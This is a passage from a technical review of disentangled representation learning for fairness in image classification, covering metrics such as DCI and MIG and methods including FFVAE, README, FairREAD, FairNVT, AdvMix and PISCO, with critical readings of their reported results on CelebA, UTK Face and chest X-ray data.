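None of these penalties refers to sex or hair colour. An entry that equals 1 for blond men and dark-haired women, and 0 for everyone else, is also independent of F, yet it mixes both factors. Locatello and other colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions, so in practice success depends on the network's design and settings and on the data.

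### Scoring the separation

To find out whether a model has separated the factors, researchers compare its codes with the true factors behind each image. DCI Disentanglement, named after a set of three scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, starts by training classifiers to predict every factor from the code. It then records how important each entry was for each factor. If pᵢₖ is the share of entry i's total importance that goes to factor k, and there are K factors, the entry's score is

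Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ pᵢₖ log_K pᵢₖ

Each entry's score ranges from 0, if it is equally useful for predicting all the factors, to 1, if it helps to predict only one. With two factors, an entry whose importance is 90% for hair colour and 10% for sex scores about 0.53. The overall score is the average of the entries' scores, weighted by their importance.

The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) scores each factor rather than each entry. It finds the two entries that carry the most information about the factor, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The overall score is the average across factors. If two entries both record sex and nothing else, DCI Disentanglement gives each a score of 1, but the MIG for sex is zero because both entries carry the same amount of information about it.

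Both scores require the true value of every factor, so researchers cannot calculate them for unlabelled photographs of people, where the method would be most useful.

### The experiment with 12,600 models

Locatello and colleagues used 12,600 models from an earlier study, which had trained them using the six methods with different penalty strengths and random starting points. The seven datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with added colours, noise or backgrounds from the painting *The Scream*, and three collections showing cars, toys and simple 3D shapes. For each model, they treated one factor in every pair as the target and the other as the protected attribute. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on 10,000 labelled codes to predict each target, which gave more than 90,000 classifiers.

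They defined unfairness as the average distance between the predictions for one group and the predictions overall:

unfairness = (1/m) Σₐ TV( P(Ŷ), P(Ŷ | A = a) )

where m is the number of groups. TV is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With yes-or-no predictions and two equally large groups, unfairness is half the demographic parity gap, so Rule 1 in the studio would score 25%.

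Unfairness reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets, even though the target and the protected attribute were independent. It also varied widely between representations of the same dataset. Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to be less unfair on every dataset. This held for all six scores except Modularity, and was strongest for DCI Disentanglement, followed by MIG.

Modularity's failure is hard to explain because it is meant to measure nearly the same property as DCI Disentanglement, which is whether each entry depends on at most one factor. Modularity estimates this from mutual information, while DCI Disentanglement uses the importance of entries to a classifier.

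Disentangled models also tended to allow more accurate predictions, which complicates the result further. When Y and A are independent, accuracy alone limits unfairness. If a classifier misclassifies a share eₐ of group a, its positive rate in that group differs from the common base rate by at most eₐ. If the groups are equally large and the overall error rate is e, unfairness is therefore at most 2e, or 10% for a classifier with a 5% error rate, however entangled its representation is.

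To separate the two effects, Locatello and colleagues compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy. They subtracted these neighbours' average unfairness and disentanglement scores from the model's own scores. More disentangled models still tended to be fairer, but the association was weaker and had more exceptions. On SmallNORB, the dataset of toy images, it disappeared for DCI Disentanglement, MIG and two other disentanglement scores. On Shapes3D, it disappeared for two scores that had shown it before the adjustment.

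They then asked how to find a fair model without labels for the protected attribute. They repeatedly picked a dataset, a random seed, a target and a protected attribute, and trained the same type of classifier on all the matching representations. The most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. Choosing the most accurate classifier is therefore a practical rule in their setting, but it may work largely because the target and the protected attribute were independent, which links accuracy to parity. On CelebA, where blond hair is much more common among women, even a classifier that made no mistakes would violate parity, so choosing the most accurate model would not be a way to find one that satisfies it.

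### How far the evidence reaches

The study measured an association across models that differed in method, penalty strength and random starting point. It did not vary disentanglement alone, so another property of the models could explain part of the result. Locatello and colleagues warn that a different collection of models might show a different relationship, and conclude only that disentanglement "may be a useful property". *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021), a survey, goes further, describing the method's effectiveness without protected-attribute labels as "demonstrated".

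Demographic parity also misses some unfairness even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group is blond, and a classifier is always right about men but flips a coin for women. It labels half of each group blond, so its measured unfairness is zero, yet its true-positive and false-positive rates both differ by 50 points between men and women.

Independence is the most restrictive assumption, because the argument relies on it twice. If sex and hair colour are correlated, an entry for sex helps to predict hair colour whenever the entry for hair colour is imperfect, so the classifier can reduce its training loss by using it. A classifier that did not use the entry for sex would still violate demographic parity, because the distribution of hair colour differs between the sexes. Träuble, Creager and colleagues found in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020)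 that unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation.

Creager and colleagues tested β-VAE and FactorVAE on a version of dSprites. Both models allowed accurate predictions with small parity gaps when the protected attribute was uncorrelated with the label. When the two were correlated, neither model reduced the gap by more than about 5 points, even though the researchers had removed the entry most correlated with the protected attribute. *Group-disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization* (2021) reports relatively small gaps for all its models on this type of data, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the set-up.

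### Tests on photographs

Few researchers have tested the idea on photographs of people. *README* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) compared a plain VAE with β-VAE and FactorVAE on CelebA and on UTK Face, a collection of faces labelled by age, ethnicity and sex. The table shows the results for β-VAE. Each gap is the average of the differences between groups in true-positive and true-negative rates. The gaps are recalculated from the published accuracy of each group because the printed average for wavy hair does not match those figures.

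| Dataset and label (protected attribute) | Equalized-odds gap, VAE → β-VAE | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, attractive (sex) | 29 → 23 | 70.6 → 68.7 | 47.5 → 48.8 |
| CelebA, wavy hair (sex) | 33 → 25 | 73.0 → 70.7 | 5.5 → 6.6 |
| CelebA, attractive (age) | 11 → 6 | 70.9 → 67.5 | 60.8 → 61.1 |
| CelebA, big nose (age) | 19 → 14 | 67.2 → 65.0 | 50.2 → 53.6 |
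| UTK Face, ethnicity (sex) | 17 → 12 | 65.2 → 60.1 | 54.3 → 48.7 |
| UTK Face, age (sex) | 30 → 21 | 60.7 → 54.3 | 40.7 → 42.5 |

The gap narrowed in all six tasks, which is the best evidence from real faces that unsupervised disentanglement makes predictions fairer. But much of the narrowing came from accuracy falling in some groups. In the last task, accuracy rose by 1.8 points for older women but fell by 13 points for young women, 8.7 for older men and 5.5 for young men. Overall accuracy ended only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing on this balanced test set.

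The comparison is also not fully unsupervised. Park and colleagues removed the one or two entries most correlated with the protected attribute from the β-VAE and FactorVAE representations, and identifying those entries requires labels for that attribute. They do not describe doing this for the plain VAE, so the smaller gaps may come from the removal rather than from better disentanglement.

Meo, Mahon and colleagues (2024), in *α-TCVAE*, came closer to repeating the original experiment. They trained six kinds of VAE, including a new one, and again found that higher DCI scores went with lower unfairness. Their datasets included 103,680 images of real objects on a robot arm, so the association extends beyond computer-generated images. But on CelebA no model learned a disentangled representation. A stricter score, based on how well single entries predict single factors, was zero for every model,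 and the researchers called the DCI and unfairness results unrealistic. The models' 48-entry codes still predicted facial attributes well, which suggests that the codes contained the information without separating it.

More recent work on photographs mostly starts from large pretrained networks. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites CLIP's representation as a much longer list of 16,384 features, only some of which are active for any one image. Like a VAE, it learns its features without labels. The researchers then tried to remove the features related to sex and measured how far the proportions of men and women in CelebA search results differed from those in the dataset.

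The standard procedure, which picks features with a linear classifier and sets them to zero, raised the average imbalance from 0.114 to 0.260, with large variation between runs. A different way of picking features reduced it to 0.061, but worst-group AUC for predicting hair colour fell from 0.755 to 0.528, close to guessing. The paper's own method instead removed a single direction from CLIP's representation. The version designed to preserve performance lowered the imbalance to 0.079 and kept worst-group AUC at 0.752. The experiment tested search results, not the original VAE methods, and it does not settle whether unsupervised features alone can make a classifier fairer. The successful method also needed photographs labelled for sex to identify what to remove.

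## The view that a labelled attribute should be isolated and discarded

In the tests on photographs, even the unsupervised methods needed labels for sex or age, if only to find which entries to delete. Supervised separation uses these labels earlier, to train the network to put the protected attribute in a chosen part of the code. Engineers then drop that part and build a classifier on the rest.

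There is a strong case for isolating and discarding a labelled attribute. With labels, engineers can train the network to isolate a chosen factor and know where to find it afterwards. New photographs don't need labels for sex or race after training, which helps where the law restricts collecting such data. If the remaining code has marginal invariance, every classifier built on it satisfies demographic parity, so one encoder could serve many tasks.

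Separating an attribute also preserves more information than training it out of the representation. A user with a good reason to consider sex, as in some medical diagnoses, can keep the part of the code that holds it, while other users can drop it.

### The Flexibly Fair VAE

Creager and colleagues designed an early and influential version of this method, the Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE). Its encoder turns an image x into a code with two parts. The part called b has one entry bⱼ for each labelled attribute aⱼ, and z holds everything else. Training maximises

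E[ log p(x | z, b) + α log p(a | b) ] − γ KL( q(z, b) ‖ q(z) Πⱼ q(bⱼ) ) − KL( q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b) )

The first term is the usual reconstruction term, and the last is the usual VAE penalty. The two middle terms separate the attributes.

The term weighted by α makes each bⱼ predict its own attribute. The model treats bⱼ as the log-odds of that attribute, so a value of 2 in the entry for "male" means a probability of about 88% that the person is male.

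The term weighted by γ penalises dependence between z and the entries of b, and among the entries of b. It resembles the total correlation penalty in FactorVAE but is less strict, because it allows the entries of z to depend on one another. Those entries do not need to be separated, because nobody plans to delete them individually.

Separation requires both terms. Without the α term, b could be pure noise, and the rest of the code, z, could be independent of b yet still contain all the information about a person's sex. Without the γ term, b would predict sex well, but z might predict it equally well. If b determines sex exactly and z is independent of b, then z is also independent of sex, which is marginal invariance.

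A user can protect sex by deleting its entry or replacing it with random noise, and can protect a combination of attributes by deleting several entries. Neither requires retraining the encoder.

Creager and colleagues first tested this on a version of dSprites in which an object's shape was correlated with its horizontal position. They deleted the entry for shape from the representation and trained a classifier to predict position. The parity gap almost disappeared with very little loss of accuracy, whereas β-VAE and FactorVAE barely narrowed it.

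### Results for subgroups in CelebA

The researchers trained FFVAE on CelebA with labels for three attributes: male, chubby and wearing eyeglasses. They then froze the encoder, deleted the relevant entries and trained a small network to predict heavy make-up, a label they had not used to train the encoder. They measured demographic parity for each of the three attributes and for 12 combinations of two, such as men without glasses.

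FFVAE matched or beat β-VAE in most of these 15 comparisons. It was more accurate at every size of parity gap for men without glasses, but no FFVAE setting produced a small gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses. Creager and colleagues concluded that neither method dominated the other.

The result is also less reliable than the one on dSprites. Creager and colleagues trained the classifiers on random draws from the code. When they used the encoder's means instead, accuracy rose but the parity gaps became very large. This suggests that the remaining code still held information about group membership, which the VAE's noise partly masked. The researchers ran the comparison themselves, and each curve they published shows only the best trade-offs from a sweep of settings. The CelebA test did not include an ordinary classifier, so it cannot show whether FFVAE improves on ordinary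 training.

### Information shared by the label and the attribute

When the label and the protected attribute are correlated, some visual cues predict both. Heavy make-up, for instance, may help predict both a person's sex and whether annotators rated the face attractive. FFVAE has no good place for such a cue, because putting it in z reveals sex and putting it in b means losing it when the user deletes b.

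Park and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they trained FFVAE on CelebA with sex as the protected attribute. The part of the code meant to be deleted predicted attractiveness with 67.4% accuracy, against 62.7% for the part meant to be kept, so deletion removed the more useful part.

Their alternative, README, divides the code into three parts of 20 entries each: one for the label, one for the protected attribute and one for information they share. A total correlation penalty discourages dependence between the parts. Two classifiers, trained with the encoder, predict the label from the first part and the attribute from the second. Two adversarial classifiers are trained to do the reverse, predicting the attribute from the first part and the label from the second, while the encoder is trained to make them fail. A shared cue would help an adversary if it were in either of the first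 two parts, so training pushes it into the third.

README then discards the attribute part and freezes the other parts. One added layer transforms the shared part, while another adversary is trained to predict the protected attribute from the result. The final classifier uses the sum of the transformed shared part and the label part.

Park and colleagues compared README with FFVAE on four CelebA tasks. The table gives true-positive rates in per cent.

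| Label (protected attribute) | FFVAE true-positive rates | README true-positive rates | Overall accuracy (%), plain VAE → FFVAE → README |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive (sex) | men 54.9, women 73.4 | men 66.2, women 67.6 | 70.6 → 62.7 → 64.1 |
| Wavy hair (sex) | men 4.5, women 25.7 | men 3.8, women 17.2 | 73.0 → 67.7 → 66.1 |
| Attractive (age) | young 70.4, older 62.3 | young 76.5, older 72.7 | 70.9 → 64.2 → 65.5 |
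| Big nose (age) | young 50.8, older 56.2 | young 48.2, older 47.5 | 67.2 → 63.0 → 63.9 |

They report reductions in the equal-opportunity gap of 16.4, 7.7, 4.3 and 3.1 points, in the same order. The last figure looks like a mistake, since the two gaps they print for big noses, 5.3 and 1.2 points, differ by 4.1. On UTK Face, with sex as the protected attribute, README reduced the gap from 9.8 to 2.3 points when predicting ethnicity and from 13.6 to 2.0 when predicting age. But its accuracy for age was only 54.1%, close to guessing.

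The largest improvement, for attractiveness and sex, came partly from more accurate classification. README correctly classified more of the men labelled attractive than FFVAE did, and more of the people of both sexes without that label. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 55.8%, compared with 46.5% for FFVAE and 47.5% for the plain VAE.

The result for wavy hair is a case of levelling down: the gap between women and men narrowed because the classifiers missed more of the women and men who had wavy hair. The plain VAE found 52.7% of the women with wavy hair, FFVAE 25.7% and README 17.2%. The rate for men, which was 5.5% with the plain VAE, also fell.

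README also had an advantage in training. Its encoder used the labels for the task, while FFVAE's encoder did not. Park and colleagues tested how much each addition mattered by adding them to FFVAE one at a time, using attractiveness and sex:

| Version | Equal-opportunity gap (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 17.7 | 62.7 |
| With task labels | 15.6 | 65.3 |
| With task labels and adversaries | 3.4 | 64.1 |
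| With a shared part, which the classifier ignores | 1.8 | 60.3 |
| With the shared part used unchanged | 19.8 | 67.1 |
| Full README, with the shared part transformed | 1.3 | 64.1 |

The adversaries account for most of the reduction in the gap. Adding the shared part and transforming it narrowed the gap by only another 2.1 points, with no change in accuracy. That difference could be chance, because Park and colleagues reported no repeated runs. They also ran all the models themselves, compared README only with other VAEs, and reported no tuning of the competing methods.

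Some methods nevertheless still keep a place for shared information. *FADES* directs it into a separate code using conditional mutual information, which measures how much information two variables share once a third is known. Ma, Xiao and colleagues also add a code for correlated information in *CAD-VAE*, arguing that strict independence is often unrealistic when the label and the attribute are naturally correlated.

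### Orthogonal codes

Another way to separate two codes is to make them point in different directions. *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, 2020) trains an encoder with one code for the task and another for the protected attribute. The VAE penalty pulls the codes towards reference distributions whose means are at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). An additional loss discourages the task code from revealing the attribute. This loss is smallest when a classifier that predicts the attribute from the task code gives every possible value the same probability.

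Orthogonality does not make two codes independent, and in most of the experiments neither the orthogonal means nor the additional loss helped noticeably without the other. The full method hid unwanted information well. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals, it cut a classifier's accuracy at identifying the exact class from 30.7% to 14.5%, while accuracy on the actual task, identifying the broader category, fell only from 72.0% to 70.7%.

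However, these tests provide little evidence about fairness to people. The hidden properties in the image experiments were object classes and the direction of the light on a face, and Sarhan and colleagues did not measure differences in error rates between groups.

### Separating disease from demographics in chest X-rays

Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, combined supervised separation with a method that makes patients with the same diagnosis look alike to the classifier. A single DenseNet, rather than an autoencoder, turns each X-ray into a common representation, and two small networks, called heads, convert it into a disease code and a demographic code of 128 entries each. Training makes the disease code predict the diagnosis and the demographic code predict age, sex and ethnicity. For a new patient, the system uses only the disease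 code.

Two decorrelation losses discourage the codes from sharing information. The first works on individual entries:

L₁ = (1 / (|C| h²)) Σ꜀ ‖ Z̃_d⁽ᶜ⁾ (Z̃_a⁽ᶜ⁾)ᵀ ‖²

Here C is the set of diagnostic classes in the current batch of images, and h is the number of entries in each code. The matrices Z̃_d⁽ᶜ⁾ and Z̃_a⁽ᶜ⁾ hold the disease and demographic codes of the patients in class c, with the class average subtracted. Multiplying them gives one number for each pair of entries, which is large if the two entries rise and fall together. The loss adds up the squares of these numbers. Training holds the demographic code fixed when applying this loss, so only the disease code adapts.

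Because the loss subtracts the average within each class, it penalises only associations among patients with the same diagnosis. The disease code can still differ on average between age groups, as it should if the disease is more common among older patients. The goal is therefore class-conditional invariance, which guarantees equalized odds, but the loss captures only linear associations. For example, if a demographic entry takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a disease entry is always its square, the loss is zero even though the disease entry depends on the demographic one.

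The second loss can detect such relationships because it compares distances between patients. For every pair in the batch, it measures how far apart their disease codes are and how far apart their demographic codes are. Sun and colleagues arrange these distances in two matrices and centre them so that each row and column averages zero. With A_d and A_a for the centred matrices, the loss is

L₂ = max(0, ⟨A_d, A_a⟩) / √( ⟨A_d, A_d⟩ ⟨A_a, A_a⟩ + ε )

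where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The loss is high when patients with similar demographics also have similar disease codes. Unlike the first loss, it uses the whole batch without separating the diagnoses. It therefore pushes towards marginal invariance, which conflicts with accurate diagnosis when disease rates differ between groups. Sun and colleagues give it a weight of 1 and do not test the two losses separately, so the size of this conflict is unknown.

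The third component, cross-group alignment, uses contrastive learning, which moves the codes of matching images closer together and those of non-matching images further apart. Two images match if the patients have the same diagnosis. Because the same disease can look different from one patient to another, the network learns three typical patterns for each diagnosis and gives more weight to matching pairs that resemble the same pattern. An extra loss trains the network to assign two altered copies of an X-ray to the same patterns.

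The weights also depend on demographics. A pair of patients with the same diagnosis counts twice as much if they differ in age group, sex and ethnicity as it does if they share all three. A pair with different diagnoses instead has a weight of 1 if the patients share all three and about 0.14 if they differ in all three. The network therefore learns to tell sick from healthy patients mainly from pairs where demographics cannot help.

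### Results across eight groups

Sun and colleagues trained classifiers for four CheXpert labels: no finding, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They tested the classifiers on 34,809 images, dividing patients into eight groups by sex, ethnicity (white or non-white) and age (below or above 60). The table shows averages over the four labels, in per cent or percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates.

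| Method | Equalized-odds gap | AUC gap | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.41 | 5.95 | 83.80 | 76.44 |
| Resampling | 14.30 | 5.78 | 83.09 | 75.98 |
| GroupDRO | 12.43 | 5.42 | 82.07 | 74.99 |
| DANN | 15.73 | 5.56 | 81.83 | 74.11 |
| FairAdaBN | 14.10 | 5.95 | 82.02 | 74.70 |
| FairREAD | 19.44 | 6.46 | 82.08 | 74.07 |
| Sun and colleagues | 10.86 | 5.01 | 83.36 | 75.47 |

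The new method reduced the equalized-odds gap by 4.55 points and lost less than half a point of AUC. It beat every other fairness method tested on both gaps and on AUC. This is some of the best recent evidence for supervised separation, because it comes from real medical images, includes ordinary training as a baseline and uses a metric suited to diagnosis.

However, GroupDRO, which trains the classifier to lower its loss on the group where it is highest, achieved about two-thirds of the reduction without separation, though it lost more AUC. DANN, which uses an adversary to remove demographic information, had a slightly larger gap than ordinary training.

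Sun and colleagues also trained versions of their system without some of its components. With only the two labelled heads, the gap was 16.67 points, worse than with ordinary training. Adding the decorrelation losses lowered it to 14.28, adding alignment instead raised it to 17.72, and adding both lowered it to 10.86. Giving demographics their own labelled code did not narrow the gap by itself, and most of the improvement depended on combining the two kinds of loss.

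The researchers ran every method themselves but did not report how they tuned the competing ones or whether they repeated the training. FairREAD's own experiments give a rough idea of how much such results vary. Across five training splits of CheXpert, the average gap for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A reduction of 4.55 points is much larger than that, but the difference of about one point between ordinary training and decorrelation alone is not.

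Sun and colleagues also give no error rates for individual groups, so the published results do not show which groups benefited, and some of the narrowing may be levelling down. Balanced accuracy fell by about one point, so gains did not outweigh losses overall.

### Two experiments with FairREAD

FairREAD did worst in that comparison, with a gap 4 points larger than with ordinary training. Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024), who designed the method, had instead reported in *FairREAD* that it reduced the average gap on CheXpert from 16.8 to 12.9 points and raised AUC from 81.9% to 83.9%.

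FairREAD first isolates demographic information and then puts some of it back. Its encoder learns a disease code that is orthogonal to the features of a second network trained to predict age, sex and race, and an adversary helps keep demographic information out of the code. The system then rescales the code using the patient's recorded age, sex and race, so that the classifier can account for genuine medical differences. It also gives each of the eight demographic groups its own threshold for a positive diagnosis, chosen to make the group's true-positive and true-negative rates as close to each other as possible.

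Much of the effect comes from setting a separate threshold for each group. A classifier with true-positive and true-negative rates of 80% in every group satisfies equalized odds exactly. With a single threshold, restoring demographic information can widen the gap in error rates between groups. Scores tend to rise in groups where the disease is common, so more people in those groups cross the threshold, whether or not they are sick.

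| | Gao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels tested | cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pneumonia, fracture | cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, no finding |
| Training data | altered to enlarge group differences in disease rates | no such alteration reported |
| Thresholds | one per group, for every method | not reported |
| Repetition | five training splits | none reported |
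| Gap, ordinary training | 16.8 | 15.41 |
| Gap, FairREAD | 12.9 | 19.44 |

Gao and colleagues found that FairREAD is sensitive to the choice of threshold. With the same trained models, switching to a standard threshold of 0.5 raised the gap from 12.9 to 37.7 points. Fitting thresholds with Youden's J, another common method, gave a gap of 17.6 points, more than the 16.8 for ordinary training with the original thresholds. A different threshold rule could therefore explain the whole reversal, although the different labels and training data may also have contributed.

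Tuning could also have favoured each team's own method. Gao and colleagues searched a grid of 84 settings for FairREAD but do not describe a similar search for the methods they compared it with.

FairREAD's results weaken the case for discarding the isolated attribute. FCRO, one of the methods it was compared with, uses the same kind of orthogonality but does not add demographic information back. It narrowed the gap by only 0.6 points compared with ordinary training and lowered AUC from 81.9% to 78.8%. FairAdaBN, which uses separate normalisation layers for each group and no disentanglement, reduced the gap to 14.1 points and raised AUC to 82.6%. Some of FairREAD's advantage may therefore come from using the patient's demographics, which the ordinary classifier used only through its thresholds. An ordinary classifier given the same information would have been a useful comparison.

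FCRO did better on MIMIC-CXR, another X-ray collection, where it reduced the gap from 47.1 to 39.5 points for cardiomegaly and from 30.4 to 19.3 points for pleural effusion. FairREAD reduced the gaps to 37.8 and 16.6 points, respectively, but with both methods the remaining cardiomegaly gaps were about three times as large as those on CheXpert.

### Adding noise instead of deleting

Many image classifiers now start from a large pretrained network, which takes a lot of computation to retrain. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adapts supervised separation to such networks. It keeps a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) unchanged and attaches two sets of small trainable layers (adapters). One set produces a task code eₜ and the other a protected-attribute code eₛ.

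FairNVT does not drop the protected code but buries it in noise. It limits the length of eₛ to a maximum C and adds random noise with a standard deviation of Cσ to each entry. It then joins the noisy code to eₜ and passes both to the classifier. Training minimises

L = L_task + β₁ L_attribute + β₂ L_orth + β₃ L_DP

L_task and L_attribute are the prediction losses for the label and the protected attribute. L_orth penalises similarity between the directions of the two codes and statistical dependence between eₜ and the attribute. L_DP is the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities of a positive label, so it directly penalises departures from demographic parity.

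Tang and colleagues compared FairNVT with ordinary training and four other fairness methods, two of which they reimplemented. They averaged three runs of each method and chose the settings with the highest accuracy on validation images. The first three tasks in the table use CelebA and the last uses UTK Face. The equalized-odds gap here is the mean of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates.

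| Label (protected attribute) | Gap, ordinary training → FairNVT | Smallest gap among the other four methods | Accuracy (%), ordinary training → FairNVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (sex) | 5.2 → 2.5 | 1.8 | 89.6 → 93.1 |
| Big nose (age) | 22.0 → 11.1 | 11.0 | 81.2 → 83.4 |
| Wavy hair (sex) | 27.6 → 17.1 | 16.1 | 84.4 → 87.8 |
| Sex (age) | 3.1 → 0.9 | 1.1 | 97.3 → 97.7 |

FairNVT narrowed the gap and raised accuracy in all four tasks, so the gap did not shrink simply because the classifier got worse for everyone. But the ordinary classifier may have been a weak baseline. It was less accurate than all five fairness methods on smiling and big noses, even though it was trained only for accuracy. Tuning it better might have reduced FairNVT's advantage.

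Separation contributed less to fairness than these results suggest. With only a task adapter and the demographic parity loss, the gap was 1.4 points for smiling and 9.9 for big noses, smaller than with the full method. Adding the protected-attribute adapter raised the gaps to 3.3 and 13.0, because the classifier could then use the information in that adapter. The orthogonality loss and the noise together reduced them to 2.5 and 11.1.

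With each version at its most accurate setting, the full method was more accurate than the version that had only the parity loss, by 1.7 points for smiling and 2.7 for big noses. Across all the settings they tried, Tang and colleagues found that the full method usually offered the best available trade-off between fairness and accuracy, or came close to it. Isolating the attribute therefore mainly reduced the accuracy lost in making the classifier fairer.

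FairNVT also adds the noise when classifying new images, so the same photograph can receive different answers at different times. Anyone who could average 50 noisy codes for each CelebA photograph could recover the person's sex 92.5% of the time.

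## The view that protected attributes can be treated as image style

Supervised separation encodes a protected attribute in its own part of the representation, so it needs images labelled with that attribute. Researchers who treat the attribute as style try to avoid this labelling. They train the classifier to rely on an image's content and to make the same prediction whatever its style. If skin tone is part of style, the classifier should learn to ignore it along with lighting, make-up and background.

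This approach is attractive partly because it avoids labels, as unsupervised disentanglement did. A generator can also produce photographs missing from the training data, such as smiling people with an unusual combination of skin tone and lighting. Accuracy may rise too, because the classifier trains on its actual task with more varied images.

### Three premises

The argument has three premises: the protected attribute is part of an image's style, a generator can change the style alone, and a classifier that ignores style treats groups more equally. The third premise does not follow from the other two, and Jung and colleagues tested it separately with edited pairs of images.

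Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, state the first premise formally. They write an image as x = dec(z∥, z⊥), where dec is a generator, z∥ is the content code and z⊥ is the style code. Style is then whatever satisfies

P(Y | z∥, z⊥) = P(Y | z∥)

Once the content is known, the style adds no information about the label. Whether a protected attribute meets this condition depends on the task. Skin tone plausibly does when the label is whether the person is smiling, as does sex when the label is hair colour and the hair is clearly visible.

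The second premise requires that giving an image a new z⊥ changes nothing relevant to the label. Existing models achieve this only partly. *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* (Liu, Thermos and colleagues, 2020) reports the correlation between content and style codes on a scale from 0 to 1. In synthetic images with independent factors, the correlation between true content and style was 0.17. In MUNIT, a network that redraws images in another visual style, it was 0.44. Removing the layers that strip style from MUNIT's content code raised it to 0.66, yet the redrawn images looked no less realistic. Liu and colleagues warn that forcing more separation can hurt performance. They studied image translation, segmentation and pose estimation, so their results concern separation, not fairness.

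### Training on the hardest mixtures

Gowal and colleagues built their method, AdvMix, on StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces. StyleGAN works from coarse to fine resolution and takes a separate code at each level. The coarse codes control large-scale properties such as pose, while the fine codes mainly control colours. Gowal and colleagues treated the coarse codes as content and the codes for resolutions of 128 × 128 and above as style. Combining the coarse codes of one photograph with the fine codes of another gives the first person's face a new colouring, which can include different make-up or skin tone.

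The method first finds the codes for each training photograph by adjusting an average code until StyleGAN reproduces the picture. Several codes can produce the same picture, and not all of them mix well, so an extra loss favours codes whose mixtures still resemble the original. AdvMix then draws a random style and adjusts it in small steps to increase the classifier's loss. It repeats this search from five random styles and trains the classifier on the most damaging mixture, with the original label:

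min over θ of E[ max over z̃⊥ of L( f_θ(dec(z∥, z̃⊥)), y ) ]

Here f_θ is the classifier and z̃⊥ is the replacement style. The classifier can lower this loss only by better classifying each photograph in the colouring that makes it hardest to classify.

Searching for hard cases, as AdvMix does, helps when some styles are rare. In a test with handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGAN on images in which 99.9% of the digits were red. A classifier trained on random mixtures reached 53.6% accuracy on digits of all colours, compared with 85.0% for AdvMix. With balanced colours, random mixing did slightly better, at 88.6% against 85.1%. The same problem could arise with faces if a generator had learned mostly from images of pale-skinned people and seldom produced dark skin at random.

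On CelebA, AdvMix raised accuracy at detecting smiles from 90.22% to 92.29%, cutting the error rate by 21%. Random mixing reached only 90.36%. AdvMix also gained 1.1 to 2.1 points on three other attributes, which the researchers did not name because they were sensitive.

A second test measured robustness directly by trying to find, for each test photograph, a style that would make the classifier wrong. The ordinary smile detector remained correct on 18.6% of photographs and AdvMix on 74.6%. The comparison favours AdvMix because its training used the same generator and search procedure, but the ordinary detector clearly depended on colouring.

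None of these figures compares groups of people, so Gowal and colleagues' results do not rule out a wider gap in accuracy between groups. Such a gap can widen even when overall accuracy rises. Suppose 80% of the photographs show light-skinned people and 20% show dark-skinned people. If the error rate fell from 9% to 6% for light-skinned people and rose from 14% to 16% for dark-skinned people, the overall rate would fall from 10% to 8%, but the gap would double from 5 to 10 points.

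The researchers' one observation about skin tone is that brighter skin and rosy cheeks tended to push the ordinary detector towards "smiling". They suggest that the altered pictures looked like flash photographs, in which people smile more often. If so, the detector had learned a cue that could disadvantage dark-skinned people, and AdvMix might help them. But the fine codes change skin tone and lighting together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

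StyleGAN's division between coarse and fine codes is also unrelated to the task. Sex and age show partly in the shape of a face, which AdvMix doesn't change. It does change colouring, including hair colour, so if it were applied to the hair-colour classifier, it could turn a blond person's hair dark and keep the label "blond". Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable representation is rarely available, because people do not always know which variations should affect the label.

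### Removing style from a pretrained network's features

A simpler method leaves the pretrained network unchanged and removes style from its features. Ngweta, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations*, assume that the features u are a linear mixture of underlying factors z, some of them content and some style:

u = Az

The matrix A must preserve all the information in z. Earlier theoretical work motivates this assumption by showing that, under certain conditions, contrastive learning can recover the true factors up to a rotation.

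The method, PISCO, needs a way to change each style on purpose. To remove the effect of rotation, for example, the researchers rotate every training image and compute the features of the original and the copy. A linear regression that predicts −1 for originals and +1 for copies finds the direction in u that represents rotation. PISCO then looks for content directions, which are the leading eigenvectors of

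UᵀU / (n(m + 1)) − λ ΔᵀΔ / (nm)

where n is the number of images and m the number of styles. U contains the features of all the originals and copies, and Δ contains the differences between each copy and its original. The first term favours directions in which images differ a lot, and the second penalises directions in which a change of style moves the features. A larger λ removes style more strictly. The final classifier uses only the content directions.

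Ngweta and colleagues prove that, with enough images and a very large λ, PISCO separates content from style exactly. The proof assumes that the linear model is correct and that the edits don't change the content.

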